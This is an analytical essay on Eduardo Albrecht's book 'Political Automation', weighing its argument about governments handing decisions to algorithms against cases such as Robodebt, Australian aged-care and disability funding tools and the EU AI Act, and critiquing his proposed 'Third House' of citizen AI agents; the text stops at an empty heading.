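# Eduardo Albrecht's "Political Automation": argument, structure and reception

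## The book, its author and its plan

*Political Automation: An Introduction to AI in Government and Its Impact on Citizens* (2025), by the political anthropologist Eduardo Albrecht, is about governments that use artificial intelligence to make decisions about the people they govern. According to the publisher's description, reprinted by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, governments now routinely use AI to determine how much privacy a person can enjoy, how far they can travel, which public benefits they may receive and what they can say in public. Albrecht asks what say citizens have in these decisions. He argues that states are handing such decisions to software faster than elected bodies can follow, and he ends by proposing a new legislative chamber, the Third House, in which an AI agent would represent each citizen.

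Oxford University Press published *Political Automation* as an e-book on 21 February 2025 and in print on 7 March, according to retail listings at Readzis and jpc. The hardback has 278 pages and 20 black-and-white photographs. The Library of Congress record at the front is dated December 2024, so the text can hardly reflect what governments and AI companies have done since. Readers have to turn to Albrecht's interviews for his view of later developments.

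The word "introduction" in the subtitle suggests that the book is meant for newcomers, as do the two long lists of further reading at the end, which specialists would need less. Alessandro Bellantoni of the Open Government Partnership, in an endorsement printed by the publisher, expects the book to appeal to scholars, policymakers, practitioners, activists and civil society groups.

Albrecht is a professor at Mercy University in New York, where he directs the program in international relations and diplomacy, and he also teaches at Columbia and the City University of New York. He used to be a senior fellow at the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research. More importantly for the book, he has helped build the kind of system he writes about. His Mercy University faculty profile describes work with software that collects large amounts of online language, combines it with satellite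 images and economic indicators, and tries to predict electoral violence, ethnic clashes and other unrest. Researchers also do fieldwork with the groups concerned and keep revising the models based on what they learn, an approach Albrecht calls "prosthetic ethnography". The book's Third House applies, on a much larger scale, the same idea that real people should keep correcting a model of themselves. Albrecht has since co-founded a company, Dublr, that builds AI stand-ins for populations, so he now has a commercial interest in the idea.

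His last major paper before the book, *Predictive Technologies in Conflict Prevention* (Albrecht, 2023), was more cautious. It reviewed the tools that the United Nations uses to watch for conflict. One of them, Qatalog, automatically follows public radio talk shows and Twitter streams in 39 languages. Albrecht found that it tracked current and past trends but made no forecasts, and he doubted that commercial tools could forecast precisely enough to be useful in the field. He also warned of automation bias, the documented tendency of people to be less critical of a suggestion when a machine makes it. Yet he thought that predictive tools were bound to become more central to the UN's work, and he recommended that it test them in a controlled setting before approving them for wider use. The book also expects such technology to spread whatever people think of it, but it proposes a more ambitious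 remedy, a legislature rather than a testing procedure.

### Governing AI and governing with AI

*Political Automation* is about how governments use AI to govern, whereas "AI governance" usually refers to rules for companies such as Meta and Microsoft. Albrecht told his Columbia colleagues in an interview, *AI in Government* (Wang, 2025), "Instead of AI governance, it's AI in governance." A City University profile, *Eduardo Albrecht* (Colin Powell School), still gives an earlier version of the book's subtitle, with "AI in Governance" instead of "AI in Government".

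Albrecht thinks that lawmakers have focused on companies and neglected the state. He gives the example of the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in September 2024, in *Political Machines* (2025), an article he wrote for The Global Observatory around the book's release. The compact sets a general goal of transparent and accountable AI and calls on technology companies to open up their systems, but it has no specific provision requiring governments to open up theirs.

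The regulation of corporate AI and of government AI overlaps, though. Albrecht notes that the European Union's AI Act puts stricter requirements on high-risk systems, including those that government agencies use. Agencies also often rely on private contractors to build and maintain their software, so rules for vendors affect the state's tools too. The remaining difference is that a welfare claimant who distrusts an agency can't go elsewhere, as a company's customer usually can.

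Albrecht calls the systems themselves "political machines", which he defines in The Global Observatory as AI systems that support or automate government decision-making. This differs from the American use of the phrase for party organizations that traded jobs and favors for votes. The interview with Wang gives a narrower definition, "AI-driven autonomous decision-making systems". A program that sorts files for a clerk, who then decides, is a political machine only under the broader definition. That definition fits his examples better, but it also makes the term easier to apply to almost any AI system used in government.

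Albrecht calls this automation "political" because these systems make value decisions about right and wrong, with consequences for people's lives, as he said at Carnegie Council's April 2026 panel *La ética de los agentes de IA en la gobernanza global*. In the Ralph Bunche Institute's *Beyond Free Speech*, a podcast episode from the summer of 2026, he called the systems "quite mundane" and even a little boring, describing how one office after another adopts a tool to solve some small problem of its own.

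Australia's Robodebt scheme, an example from his article, is mundane in the same way. The welfare authorities used an automated calculation to identify people they had supposedly overpaid, then demanded the money back. Thousands of the debt notices were wrong, and many went to vulnerable people. The scheme ran for years before legal challenges exposed the flaw, and it ended in a settlement that Albrecht puts at AU$1.8 billion. The calculation relied on averaging a person's income over time, which doesn't require advanced AI. The harm came from treating the result as a debt until the recipient disproved it.

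When enough decisions work like this, Albrecht calls the result "algocracy", or rule by algorithms. He takes the term from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who first applied it to the workplace. Aneesh studied people in India who worked online for corporations in the United States, with no manager on the same continent, and concluded that software did much of the managing. In a passage reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Post-Industrial Decline in Bureaucratic Hierarchies*, he defines algocracy as "the rule of algorithm" and contrasts it with older forms of management that rely on layers of supervisors.

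Albrecht applies the word "algocracy" to the state rather than the firm and broadens its meaning. In his article, it is also a condition in which the public has little understanding of how the decisions that affect it are made. A government could end that ignorance by publishing every formula it uses and still rule by algorithm in Aneesh's sense, because the code would still determine what a claimant or an official can do next. This is presumably why Albrecht isn't content with transparency and wants a new institution.

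### Fieldwork and interviews

In an interview with the university where he took his first degree, John Cabot University's *Political Automation*, Albrecht described two strands of research. He did fieldwork in several regions and under different systems of government, in the settings where officials were introducing the technology. He also held in-depth interviews with civil rights activists who oppose or contest its use. The Colin Powell School profile calls the book the first to use an ethnographic framework to compare how AI changes relations between states and citizens in "the West, East, and Southern Hemisphere". (Profiles like this tend to come from the people they describe, so I-was-first claims in them deserve some caution.)

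Ethnography, which means spending time among people, watching what they do and asking them about it, suits part of this subject very well. Interviews can reveal how people find out that a program has flagged them, what the office replies when they complain, and which tactics activists try and then abandon. None of this can be learned from a technical specification. Interviews can also establish that something happens at all, for which a single well-documented case is enough.

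Interviews with activists can't establish how common the harm is, or whether the machines do more harm than the clerks they replace. If an agency automated a million benefit decisions and got 2% of them wrong, where its staff used to get 3% wrong, activists could meet any of the 20,000 people the software had wronged. Their stories would all be true, even though the software made fewer mistakes than the staff. Activists may also be seeing only a small part of the damage, because people who never learn that a program has marked them down don't call a rights group.

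Albrecht told John Cabot University that his data show traditional democratic safeguards "proving inadequate" against the speed, scale and opacity of AI systems. Fieldwork can show that safeguards failed in the cases he studied. To show that they are inadequate in general, he would also need to know how often a court, an auditor or an ombudsman caught the mistake in time, and activists are an unlikely source for that.

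Albrecht doesn't name his interviewees when he talks about the book. His article mentions several people and groups who do this sort of work, including Vidushi Marda of the rights organization ARTICLE 19 (on predictive policing in India), the Internet Freedom Foundation, also in India, and the Lawyers Hub in Kenya. The book has chapters on India and Kenya, so he may have interviewed some of them for it, but he doesn't say so.

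### Eleven chapters

After an opening chapter, the book alternates between places and themes, and each thematic chapter has a section of photographs after it.

| Chapter | Pages | Length | Photo section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Political Machines | 1–15 | 15 | |
| 2. California | 16–27 | 12 | |
| 3. The Informatized Body | 28–54 | 27 | Vitals |
| 4. Europe | 55–68 | 14 | |
| 5. Mechanics of Expression | 69–96 | 28 | Emotions |
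| 6. Africa | 97–112 | 16 | |
| 7. Digitized Biographies | 113–140 | 28 | Relations |
| 8. India | 141–157 | 17 | |
| 9. The Eye of Nations | 158–184 | 27 | Context |
| 10. Kenya | 185–194 | 10 | |
| 11. A Third House | 195–211 | 17 | |

The title of the first chapter is also Albrecht's term for the machines. The book then alternates between places and themes, starting with California and The Informatized Body. Albrecht told the Ralph Bunche Institute that his analysis starts with the way states turn the body into information, a practice he traces back to fingerprinting. Europe is followed by Mechanics of Expression, whose photographs are of "Emotions", Africa by Digitized Biographies, on relations between people, and India by The Eye of Nations, whose photo section is called "Context". The four themes match the four layers of data that Albrecht describes in the podcast, and they move outward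 from the skin to the surroundings. Kenya is the last place before the proposal.

The places are an odd set to compare, with one American state, two continents, and two countries, one of which is in one of those continents. The mix may be deliberate. Albrecht said at the Carnegie Council panel that the book breaks its subject down by levels of governance, from the local up to the United Nations, and California, India and Europe could stand for the state, national and regional levels. No place chapter covers a city or the UN, so that material is presumably in the thematic chapters. China has no chapter of its own either, although facial recognition in Chinese cities is one of the first examples in his article. If the book compares West and East, most of its material on the East has to come from India.

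The Africa and Kenya chapters total 26 pages, the same as the California and Europe chapters, and the India chapter is the longest of those about a place. Albrecht told the panel that, while researching the book, he found some of the most innovative thinking about AI and institutions in the Global South, particularly in Africa. He may therefore have included these chapters as much to present ideas from these places as to document harm.

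Going by the page numbers in the contents list, the four thematic chapters take up 110 of the 211 pages of main text, just over half. The five places get 69 pages and the Third House gets 17, about 8%. The photographs have no page numbers in the list and may account for some of the thematic total. The book is therefore mainly a survey of what states collect and how they use it, with a proposal at the end. Albrecht describes it similarly. He told the panel that most of it looks at the danger that government will become detached from the population it governs, and he told the Ralph Bunche Institute that he comes to the Third House in the conclusion.

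The Third House is more prominent in the book's publicity than in the book itself. The interview with Wang opens with it and keeps returning to it, and two of the seven sentences in the publisher's description are about it, but it takes up only 17 pages of the book. That is enough to set out an idea and defend it against the first few objections, but far too little to design a legislature. The book therefore has to rely mostly on its survey. If the fieldwork is mainly in the place chapters, as their titles suggest, the part based most directly on Albrecht's own research is about a third of the book.

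The reading list of work by scholars runs to 45 pages, and the list of work by organizations runs to 20. Together they are nearly four times as long as the proposal.

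## How decisions pass to machines, and what citizens lose

Albrecht's argument does not depend on anyone in government wanting rule by algorithm; it starts with the data states collect. He told the Ralph Bunche Institute that states now collect information about people in four layers. The innermost is the body, which once meant fingerprints and now, according to his article in The Global Observatory, includes vital signs, facial geometry and gait. The second layer is thoughts and emotions, which software infers from people's posts or facial movements. The third is relationships, meaning who knows whom and how people feel about each other and about political events. The outermost is the surroundings, from air temperature to economic indicators and relations between states.

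No human staff could read all this, so an office that wants to use it needs software. A housing department with 30,000 applications and six caseworkers might buy a program to sort the applications by urgency, then a year later let it reject the least urgent ones. The department would be trying to clear a backlog, without having decided that machines should govern. Albrecht thinks political machines have been "bubbling up" from many choices like this for decades. As AI improves, the machines take over harder work. In many cases, he says, there is almost no human in the loop, and in others the human is "on the sidelines", thinking alongside the machine.

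If Albrecht is right, this shift is hard to address through ordinary politics. Each purchase may be sensible, and the software may even do better than the clerks did. But no legislature votes on the purchases as a whole, because nobody proposes them as a whole. Legislators may not even know about them. Albrecht told Wang that a politician may have no idea how a local police agency uses AI, and he compared the process to an avalanche made of many snowballs in many parts of government. On his account, by the time the public notices, a large share of decisions has moved to systems that voters never chose.

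The step about data volume seems the weakest in the argument. A government doesn't have to use all the data it has, and an agency that can't read everything could read less or check a sample by hand. Albrecht's answer is that efficiency makes further automation tempting. This is probably a fair description of how bureaucracies behave, but someone still has to decide to automate.

### Driverless government

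Albrecht calls the result "driverless government". He told Wang that such a government needs information about its surroundings, including the people in them, just as a driverless car needs sensors that can pick out a tree, a bicycle and the road. The government then acts on a digital profile it has assembled from data about a person, while the actual person, he said on the podcast, ends up "on the outskirts".

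In this comparison, the citizen is the cyclist. The car has to track where she is and predict where she will go, but it doesn't need her opinion about the route. Citizens of a democracy expect to be passengers with some say over the destination, and Albrecht objects that the data turns them into obstacles and traffic.

The comparison is too favorable to governments in one respect, though, because their mistakes can be harder to notice than a car crash. If an agency wrongly demands money from someone and she pays, its accounts record the payment as a success.

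To explain what happens next, Albrecht draws on *Seeing Like a State* (1998), political scientist James C. Scott's book about grand government plans that failed. Scott argued that officials simplify the world to count and manage it, then act as though the simplified version were real. In one of his examples, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. The first generation of trees yielded plenty of timber, but later ones did badly because the foresters had cleared away much of what kept the soil healthy. In Albrecht's reading, a state keeps congratulating itself on its efficiency while it pushes the human component aside, until the illusion collapses, as it did in totalitarian regimes and many socialist experiments.

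Scott thought simplification ended in catastrophe only when there were also planners with far too much faith in their science, an authoritarian state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. A democracy with working courts doesn't meet those conditions, so Scott's book supports Albrecht's claim that people vanish behind their records much better than it supports his claim about the crash.

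### Robodebt

Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, is the best documented of Albrecht's cases and a good example of what Scott described. The welfare authorities obtained a person's yearly income figure from the tax office, divided it evenly into fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. The tax office has only her total for the year, A$19,500. The program averages this over 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden income of A$750 a fortnight while on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight (an invented rule, simpler than the real one), the program calculates an overpayment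 of A$300 a fortnight, or A$3,900 in total, even though she owes nothing.

The yearly total in this example is correct, but the assumption that she earned it evenly is wrong. Many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, noticed the problem in 2017 and thought, "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

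When there was a mismatch, the authorities first asked the person to explain it. If she didn't provide enough information, they treated the estimate as money owed and could take it out of her future benefits, tax refund or bank account. She might need payslips from years earlier to stop them, since the scheme went back as far as 2010.

Albrecht's count of thousands of wrong notices is far too low, and the A$1.8 billion he gives as the settlement is close to the total the government unlawfully claimed. According to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement was A$112 million, on top of refunds and the cancellation of the debts.

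In June 2026, after he wrote, the Federal Court of Australia approved a second settlement worth up to A$548.5 million (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). Of this, A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. Services Australia expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026. People who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028. SBS News puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

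Only the start of Robodebt fits the account of systems that bubble up from below. According to the royal commission that investigated the scheme, quoted at length in the 2026 judgment, officials in the Department of Human Services came up with the idea and sent it to two ministers in February 2015. One of them, Scott Morrison, signed his agreement, and the scheme then went through Cabinet "with remarkable speed" and into the May budget. Government lawyers had already warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and the proposal that reached Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging.

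This differs greatly from an office adopting a tool without much thought. In 2021 the court saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and the judge remarked that, given a choice between a stuff-up and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up. The royal commission later uncovered documents that led to claims that senior officials had known, or hadn't cared. Those claims were settled without a trial. Still, several named people had the chance to stop Robodebt, and leaving them out of an account of automation somewhat understates their responsibility.

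### AI or automation?

Robodebt didn't use AI in any ordinary sense. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* says so explicitly, although it treats the scheme as a cautionary tale for AI. The royal commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described "a system of business rules" that couldn't depart from a fixed set of actions.

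Robodebt used computers to raise more debts, aiming for as many in a week as the department usually raised in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. It achieved that pace by taking staff out of the process. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commission's finding that this was "a key factor in the harm it did".

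Albrecht can accept all of this. He told John Cabot University that the relationship between citizens and the state is changing mainly because of the volume of data about people, and he doesn't treat AI as the primary cause. On that reading, his thesis is about automation in general, and AI matters because it extends automation to work that used to need judgment. I think this is the better version of his argument, since it explains why his clearest example involves nothing more advanced than division.

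When an agency uses a fixed formula, anyone who can see the formula can find a mistake in it, as Whiteford did. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) accordingly recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. A model that has learned patterns from millions of records is much harder to check, because an expert with full access to it could still struggle to explain why it marked down a particular person. Albrecht's worries about machines too complex to understand apply to learned models, but most of the harm he can document comes from simple rules that somebody in charge didn't want to examine.

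### Borders, policing and aid

The article's other cases get only a sentence or so each, but they show how many different things "decision" can mean. Albrecht writes in The Global Observatory that Frontex, the European Union's border agency, uses automated profiling to determine which travelers receive extra scrutiny. An officer presumably still asks the questions, but the software influences whom the officer questions, and a traveler who gets pulled aside has no obvious way to find out why.

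On predictive policing in the United States, Albrecht cites research by the AI Now Institute, which found that the algorithms disproportionately target historically marginalized communities. The usual explanation is a feedback loop. The software learns from past police records and directs patrols to the places with the most recorded crime. Officers then record more crime there because they are present to see it, and the new records seem to confirm the forecast. A resident can be harmed because of her address, even if the police have no profile of her.

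In discussing India, Albrecht focuses more on who builds the policing systems. He credits Vidushi Marda of ARTICLE 19 with describing how technical experts and private contractors gain influence over public policy by creating and maintaining these systems. He doesn't give an error rate for the software in either country, or compare it with what officers did before.

Albrecht's United Nations examples differ in that the people affected may benefit. The UN's Global Pulse initiatives analyze large amounts of data to predict humanitarian crises or gauge political stability, and in 2023 its humanitarian office launched a framework for sending resources before a crisis fully develops. If the forecast is right, people get food or money sooner. However, they have no more say in the decision than a welfare claimant in Australia, and Albrecht objects to that lack of say whether or not the outcome is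 good.

### Humans on the sidelines

Two newer Australian systems are a better test of whether humans really are playing a smaller role in decisions. The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) determines how much government-funded care an older person gets at home. An assessor visits or calls and records the person's health, mobility and circumstances. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels for ongoing support (HelloCare, 2025).

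The assessor can't change that level even when she judges it clinically wrong, Liao writes in Aged Care Guide. Guidance from May 2025 had allowed assessors to adjust the tool's results. A Senate inquiry heard that the government had decided before its 2024–25 budget to remove this power, and that the change took effect on 1 November 2025. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked officials the question that became the title of The Medical Republic's article, *What are human assessors good for*.

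On paper, humans still make the decisions. An internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) explains that officials called assessment delegates decide each person's classification, but have to follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules. Some discretion remains, since the department's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 7* (2026) has a section on "Overriding the IAT Recommendation". But the humans at both ends of the process cannot depart from the formula on the funding level, which matters a great deal to the person who needs the care. Albrecht's phrase fits this very well. His idea of the digital profile does too, because the state will go by the answers on the form even if the assessor is sitting in the woman's living room.

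The tool fits the rest of his account less well. The national government introduced it through a budget and a set of rules. An assessor collects the information in an ordinary interview, so the tool doesn't depend on masses of data that no human could read. Any pressure from volume came from the number of applicants. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025. The audit office describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, and the department insists that it isn't AI.

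The tool has also drawn a lot of attention, whereas Albrecht's account would lead one to expect nobody to see it. In April 2026, the Australian Human Rights Commission supported an official investigation of it (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). By early July, the Senate had passed an opposition bill for human oversight and the minister had promised to devise his own version, Egan reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026). The Senate also backed a motion to abolish the tool, according to Aged Care Insite. None of this had yet given assessors their old power back.

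The second system is for disabled people. In December 2025, Guardian Australia reported on an internal briefing at the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the national disability insurance scheme. From mid-2026, a computer program would generate each participant's funding and support plan, and staff would have no discretion to amend it. A tribunal hearing an appeal would no longer be able to alter the plan. On its page *a new way of planning*, the NDIA assures participants that they can still ask for a review, including by the tribunal. Both accounts can be true, but a right to ask for a review is much less useful if the reviewer can't change the result. In a submission to the Senate on a bill to amend the scheme, the Human Technology Institute (2026) also warned of "hidden limitations" on review.

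These are plans and warnings, so they are weaker evidence than the IAT. Both systems, like Robodebt, are also from Australia, where this subject is unusually well documented. They show that a government can keep officials involved in decisions while taking away their discretion, but not how many other governments are doing so.

### What citizens lose

Albrecht told the Ralph Bunche Institute that he is "quite neutral" on whether the machines do more good than harm. He can be neutral on that and still think citizens lose something, because a benefits program could be quicker, cheaper and more accurate than the staff it replaced while giving claimants no part in deciding how it treats them. He does name several harms, though, and some have much better support than others.

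Albrecht's best-supported claim about what citizens lose is that they can't see or contest the decisions machines make. Robodebt is strong evidence of this. To show that the problem is widespread, Albrecht cites studies by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, which found that very few of the government AI systems it surveyed around the world had meaningful transparency measures.

He also argues that power moves to the people who calibrate the machines, mostly technical experts and contractors. Marda's work on India gives him some evidence, and the general point is hard to dispute, because whoever sets the threshold for a debt or a funding level makes policy. But the Australian cases suggest that he may be looking at the wrong people. The Robodebt claimants accused senior public servants, including the head of a department and its chief lawyer, and the government took the override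 away from aged-care assessors. Ministers gain power when they can point to the software, even though its programmers may have very little.

His most distinctive worry is about thoughts. A program reads an expression on someone's face, or a few posts on social media, and infers an emotion or an opinion. An agency then acts on it, although the person never expressed any such thing and may not hold it. Albrecht describes this as something that already happens "often", but in the interview he gives no case in which an agency denied someone a benefit or a border crossing because of an emotion it had ascribed to them. The mechanism is plausible and the frequency is anyone's guess. It would be worse than Robodebt in one way, because a woman who has lost her job can at least produce a payslip. It's hard to know what she could produce to prove that she wasn't angry. (This is where his interest in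 a right to freedom of thought comes from.)

Albrecht also warns that citizens could lose their judgment. He told Wang that machines made people physically lazy in the industrial revolution, and that thinking machines risk making them mentally lazy, so that they stop deciding what is right and wrong and become easy for governments or companies to steer. On the podcast, more than a year later, he described this as already happening, saying people were "becoming dumber" because algorithms now choose the news they used to choose for themselves. He added that AI also makes people smarter in other respects, and that he hopes the balance will be good. He supports these claims with an analogy and an everyday observation, but no measurements. Automation bias, which he discussed in his 2023 paper for the UN, is real evidence of a related problem, but a lapse over a single suggestion is different from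 a whole population losing the habit of political thought over decades.

Albrecht predicts an upper class that understands AI, can direct it and benefits from it, and a lower class that is merely subject to its decisions. He thinks this divide would be more insidious than older ones because it would affect how people think as well as what they own. He may be right, but in the cases so far, people have been subject to automated decisions because they needed something from the state. They were welfare claimants, older people who need care and disabled people who depend on public funding. Whiteford understood the averaging error in 2017, but that did not stop the scheme, which ran for two more years.

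## The Third House and the case for existing institutions

Whiteford saw what was wrong with Robodebt but had no power to stop it. Albrecht wants to give citizens that power through the Third House, which would legislate only on the government's use of AI.

### How the chamber would work

Every citizen would have a seat in the Third House, held by an AI agent that Albrecht calls her digital citizen. In an interview with Wang, he compared this agent to an avatar in Roblox or Second Life. It would start from the large amount of data that already exists about her, and she would then "drive" it by telling it what she considers good and bad. In The Global Observatory, he suggests that she could do this in conversation or by setting her preferences on a screen.

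Millions of agents would then debate online and decide together what political machines may do. Suppose a housing department wants to let its software reject the least urgent applications. The agents might debate whether software should reject anyone at all, and how much weight it should give to a disability or to years on the waiting list. Albrecht would like them to settle these questions before an agency starts using a system.

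Parliament would continue alongside the Third House, which Albrecht describes as another layer on a sandwich. He expects existing institutions to influence its shape and purpose. According to the publisher's description, which The Living Library reprints, the chamber rests on principles of direct democracy, whereas upper and lower houses are representative. Software agents cast the votes, however, so "direct" fits only if each agent votes as its owner would have.

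By April 2026, Albrecht was also considering a simpler design. He told the Carnegie Council panel that everyone in a community might spend five minutes explaining their political views to a single shared model. The model would then "more or less" represent the group in decisions that can't wait for a human. This would be a very different institution, since nobody would have their own agent and there would be no debate.

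### What Albrecht leaves open

Albrecht told the panel, "What that institution looks like again is not my job." An anthropologist can reasonably leave the design to others, but some of the missing details would determine whether the Third House was democratic at all.

Albrecht gives no voting rule for the Third House. If a bare majority of agents could approve a predictive policing system, 51% of the population could impose it on neighborhoods where few of them live. Ordinary legislatures can do this too, but constitutions and courts limit them. Albrecht doesn't explain what would limit the Third House, or what would happen if an agency ignored it or parliament allowed something it had forbidden. He told Wang that the division of authority would differ from place to place and change over time. Without the power to overrule an agency, though, the Third House could only report what citizens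 want.

Albrecht doesn't specify who could put a measure before the chamber either. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, warns that political players already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters, and in the Third House they might only have to influence the software.

Who runs that software may matter more than the voting rule. In the panel transcript, Carnegie Council's *L'éthique des agents IA dans la gouvernance mondiale* (2026), Albrecht warns of "cognitive convergence", in which people who rely on the same AI tools come to share the same thoughts and biases. Digital citizens built on one company's model could converge too. If a measure was passing by 51% to 49%, a software update that tipped two in every hundred agents from yes to no would reverse the result, though no citizen had changed her mind. A publicly built model would remove the company's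 control, but the state might then be running the software that was supposed to restrain it. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have written about one such model, Switzerland's Apertus, in a series listed in Schneier's *Rewiring Democracy Series on The Renovator* (2026).

People who opt out are another difficulty. Albrecht (2025), in *AI Agents in Global Governance*, insists that communities must be able to refuse AI representation and people must own their digital counterparts. He was writing about international organizations, but the principle ought to hold in the Third House too. Someone who refused would then lose her say over government AI, unless the state gave her an agent she didn't want. Alexis Crews, a specialist in responsible AI who also spoke at the panel, asked whether citizens want the government to use their data this way. Albrecht replied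 that governments already have too much data and that his plan wouldn't add any. The claim that it wouldn't add any is hard to reconcile with asking every citizen to record her political values.

### Speed, spread and nudging

Albrecht argues for a new chamber first because political machines make decisions far faster than elected representatives, who go to the capital to deliberate with one another. He also argues that the machines are too widespread for any representative to track. He told Wang that even a genius would still be one human being, while the systems keep multiplying.

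Albrecht also thinks it's impossible to stop AI from nudging people, because influencing behavior is what it does. He thinks a law against nudging wouldn't work, and would rather have citizens "fight fire with fire" by using AI of their own.

On a timescale of hundreds of years, Albrecht expects that parliaments may become ceremonial, like the British monarchy, though some places might abolish them and others might leave them a lot of power. He told the Ralph Bunche Institute that human representatives will eventually be "out of a job". In The Global Observatory, he wrote that the Third House "remains conceptual and would take decades to implement".

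Nobody can test a forecast on that scale, and there is little evidence on whether voters would welcome it. *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism* (König and Wenzelburger, 2026) cites a 2019 survey in which about 30% of people in countries such as Germany and the Netherlands could imagine smart machines replacing their politicians. Fewer people seem to support the idea in actual elections. In 2024, a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promised to leave every decision to an AI and won 3% of the vote, according to a review excerpted in Schneier on Security's *News in the Category "Book Reviews"*.

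### Rules and individual decisions

The argument from speed is flawed because parliaments make rules, while political machines apply them to individual cases. A legislature can set a speed limit without watching any of the millions of decisions drivers make each hour. Robodebt raised debts rapidly, but one enforceable rule against treating an averaged income as proof of a debt would have stopped all of them.

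Albrecht's point that the machines are widespread is more serious, because legislators can't make good rules about systems they have never heard of. But they don't have to track every system themselves, any more than they have to inspect restaurants. They can make agencies keep records and pay other people to check them. Albrecht's article lists several ways to do this. Finland has a public register of government AI that invites feedback, and Canada has an impact assessment for use before deployment. Others propose independent audits or specialized regulators, and in India the Internet Freedom Foundation has won more transparency by going to court. New Zealand's Algorithm Charter is much weaker, since agencies sign it voluntarily and nobody can enforce it.

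New York State is attempting something similar. Its chief AI officer, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, told the Carnegie Council panel that since 2024 state policy has forbidden agencies to let AI make decisions without human oversight. She was introducing a generative AI tool across 51 agencies with 130,000 people. She described the work as "a bunch of checklists" and said that ideally every agency would report its checks to a dashboard where her office could see the high-risk uses. In April 2026 this was still a plan.

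Madrid offers some support to both sides. According to AIthropology Lab's *AI has already entered Madrid. Politics is still catching up* (2026), the regional government had counted 220 AI projects by February 2026, with 96 already in use, most of them in healthcare. The count shows that it is possible to keep track of these systems. But the government didn't send its first AI bill to the regional assembly until September, after officials had put dozens of systems to work.

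Lawmakers can ban the worst kinds of nudging without banning all influence. The EU's AI Act, for instance, prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's behavior and are likely to cause significant harm. The avalanche metaphor also makes AI seem like a natural disaster. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, argued on a Carnegie Council podcast that technology reflects deliberate human decisions about what to build.

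Even if citizens need their own AI, they don't necessarily need a separate chamber for it. In *‘Digital citizen vigilance’ makes republican theory real*, Margetts (2026) argues that people already hold officials to account in real time through social media, and can now also use AI to analyze government documents. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Page (2026) suggests that AI agents could check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements. A welfare claimant with such an agent could check the arithmetic behind a debt notice and draft an appeal, but she would still need a court or tribunal with the power to cancel the debt.

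### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is a good test of whether legislatures can keep up, because it covers government systems and lawmakers have already had to amend it. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, which include record-keeping and human oversight, were due to apply to uses such as law enforcement from August 2026. In July 2026, lawmakers postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. They also moved the deadline for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

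Many government systems have even longer to comply. Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the duties generally don't apply to a high-risk system already in use before the new date, unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 31 December 2030 as the deadline for AI components of certain large EU databases, including those for borders, visas and asylum. A traveler could therefore wait more than six years after the Act entered into force for some of its protections.

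This is good evidence for Albrecht's view that the law lags behind the technology, but weaker evidence that parliaments cause the delay. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, attributes the problem to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. The legislature acted fairly quickly. The European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and it became law about eight months later. Lawmakers also used it to add a ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

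Turning a general duty into something an inspector can check took the longest. A Third House would have to do this too. Even after millions of agents voted for "fair" welfare software, somebody would have to work out what counts as fair and test for it. And if the chamber would take decades to build, even the 2030 deadlines will arrive before it is ready.

Albrecht told the Ralph Bunche Institute that he is "completely for" transparency rules, audits and similar measures. He called them the first line of defense, but he doesn't think they are enough. Even if citizens won all the legal battles, he argues, they would still be leaving the deliberation to machines. This is a better argument than the one from speed, since regulation alone wouldn't give people a say. But it's an argument for participation, which an assembly of randomly chosen citizens could provide by reviewing an agency's software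 and deliberating themselves.

### Two rights

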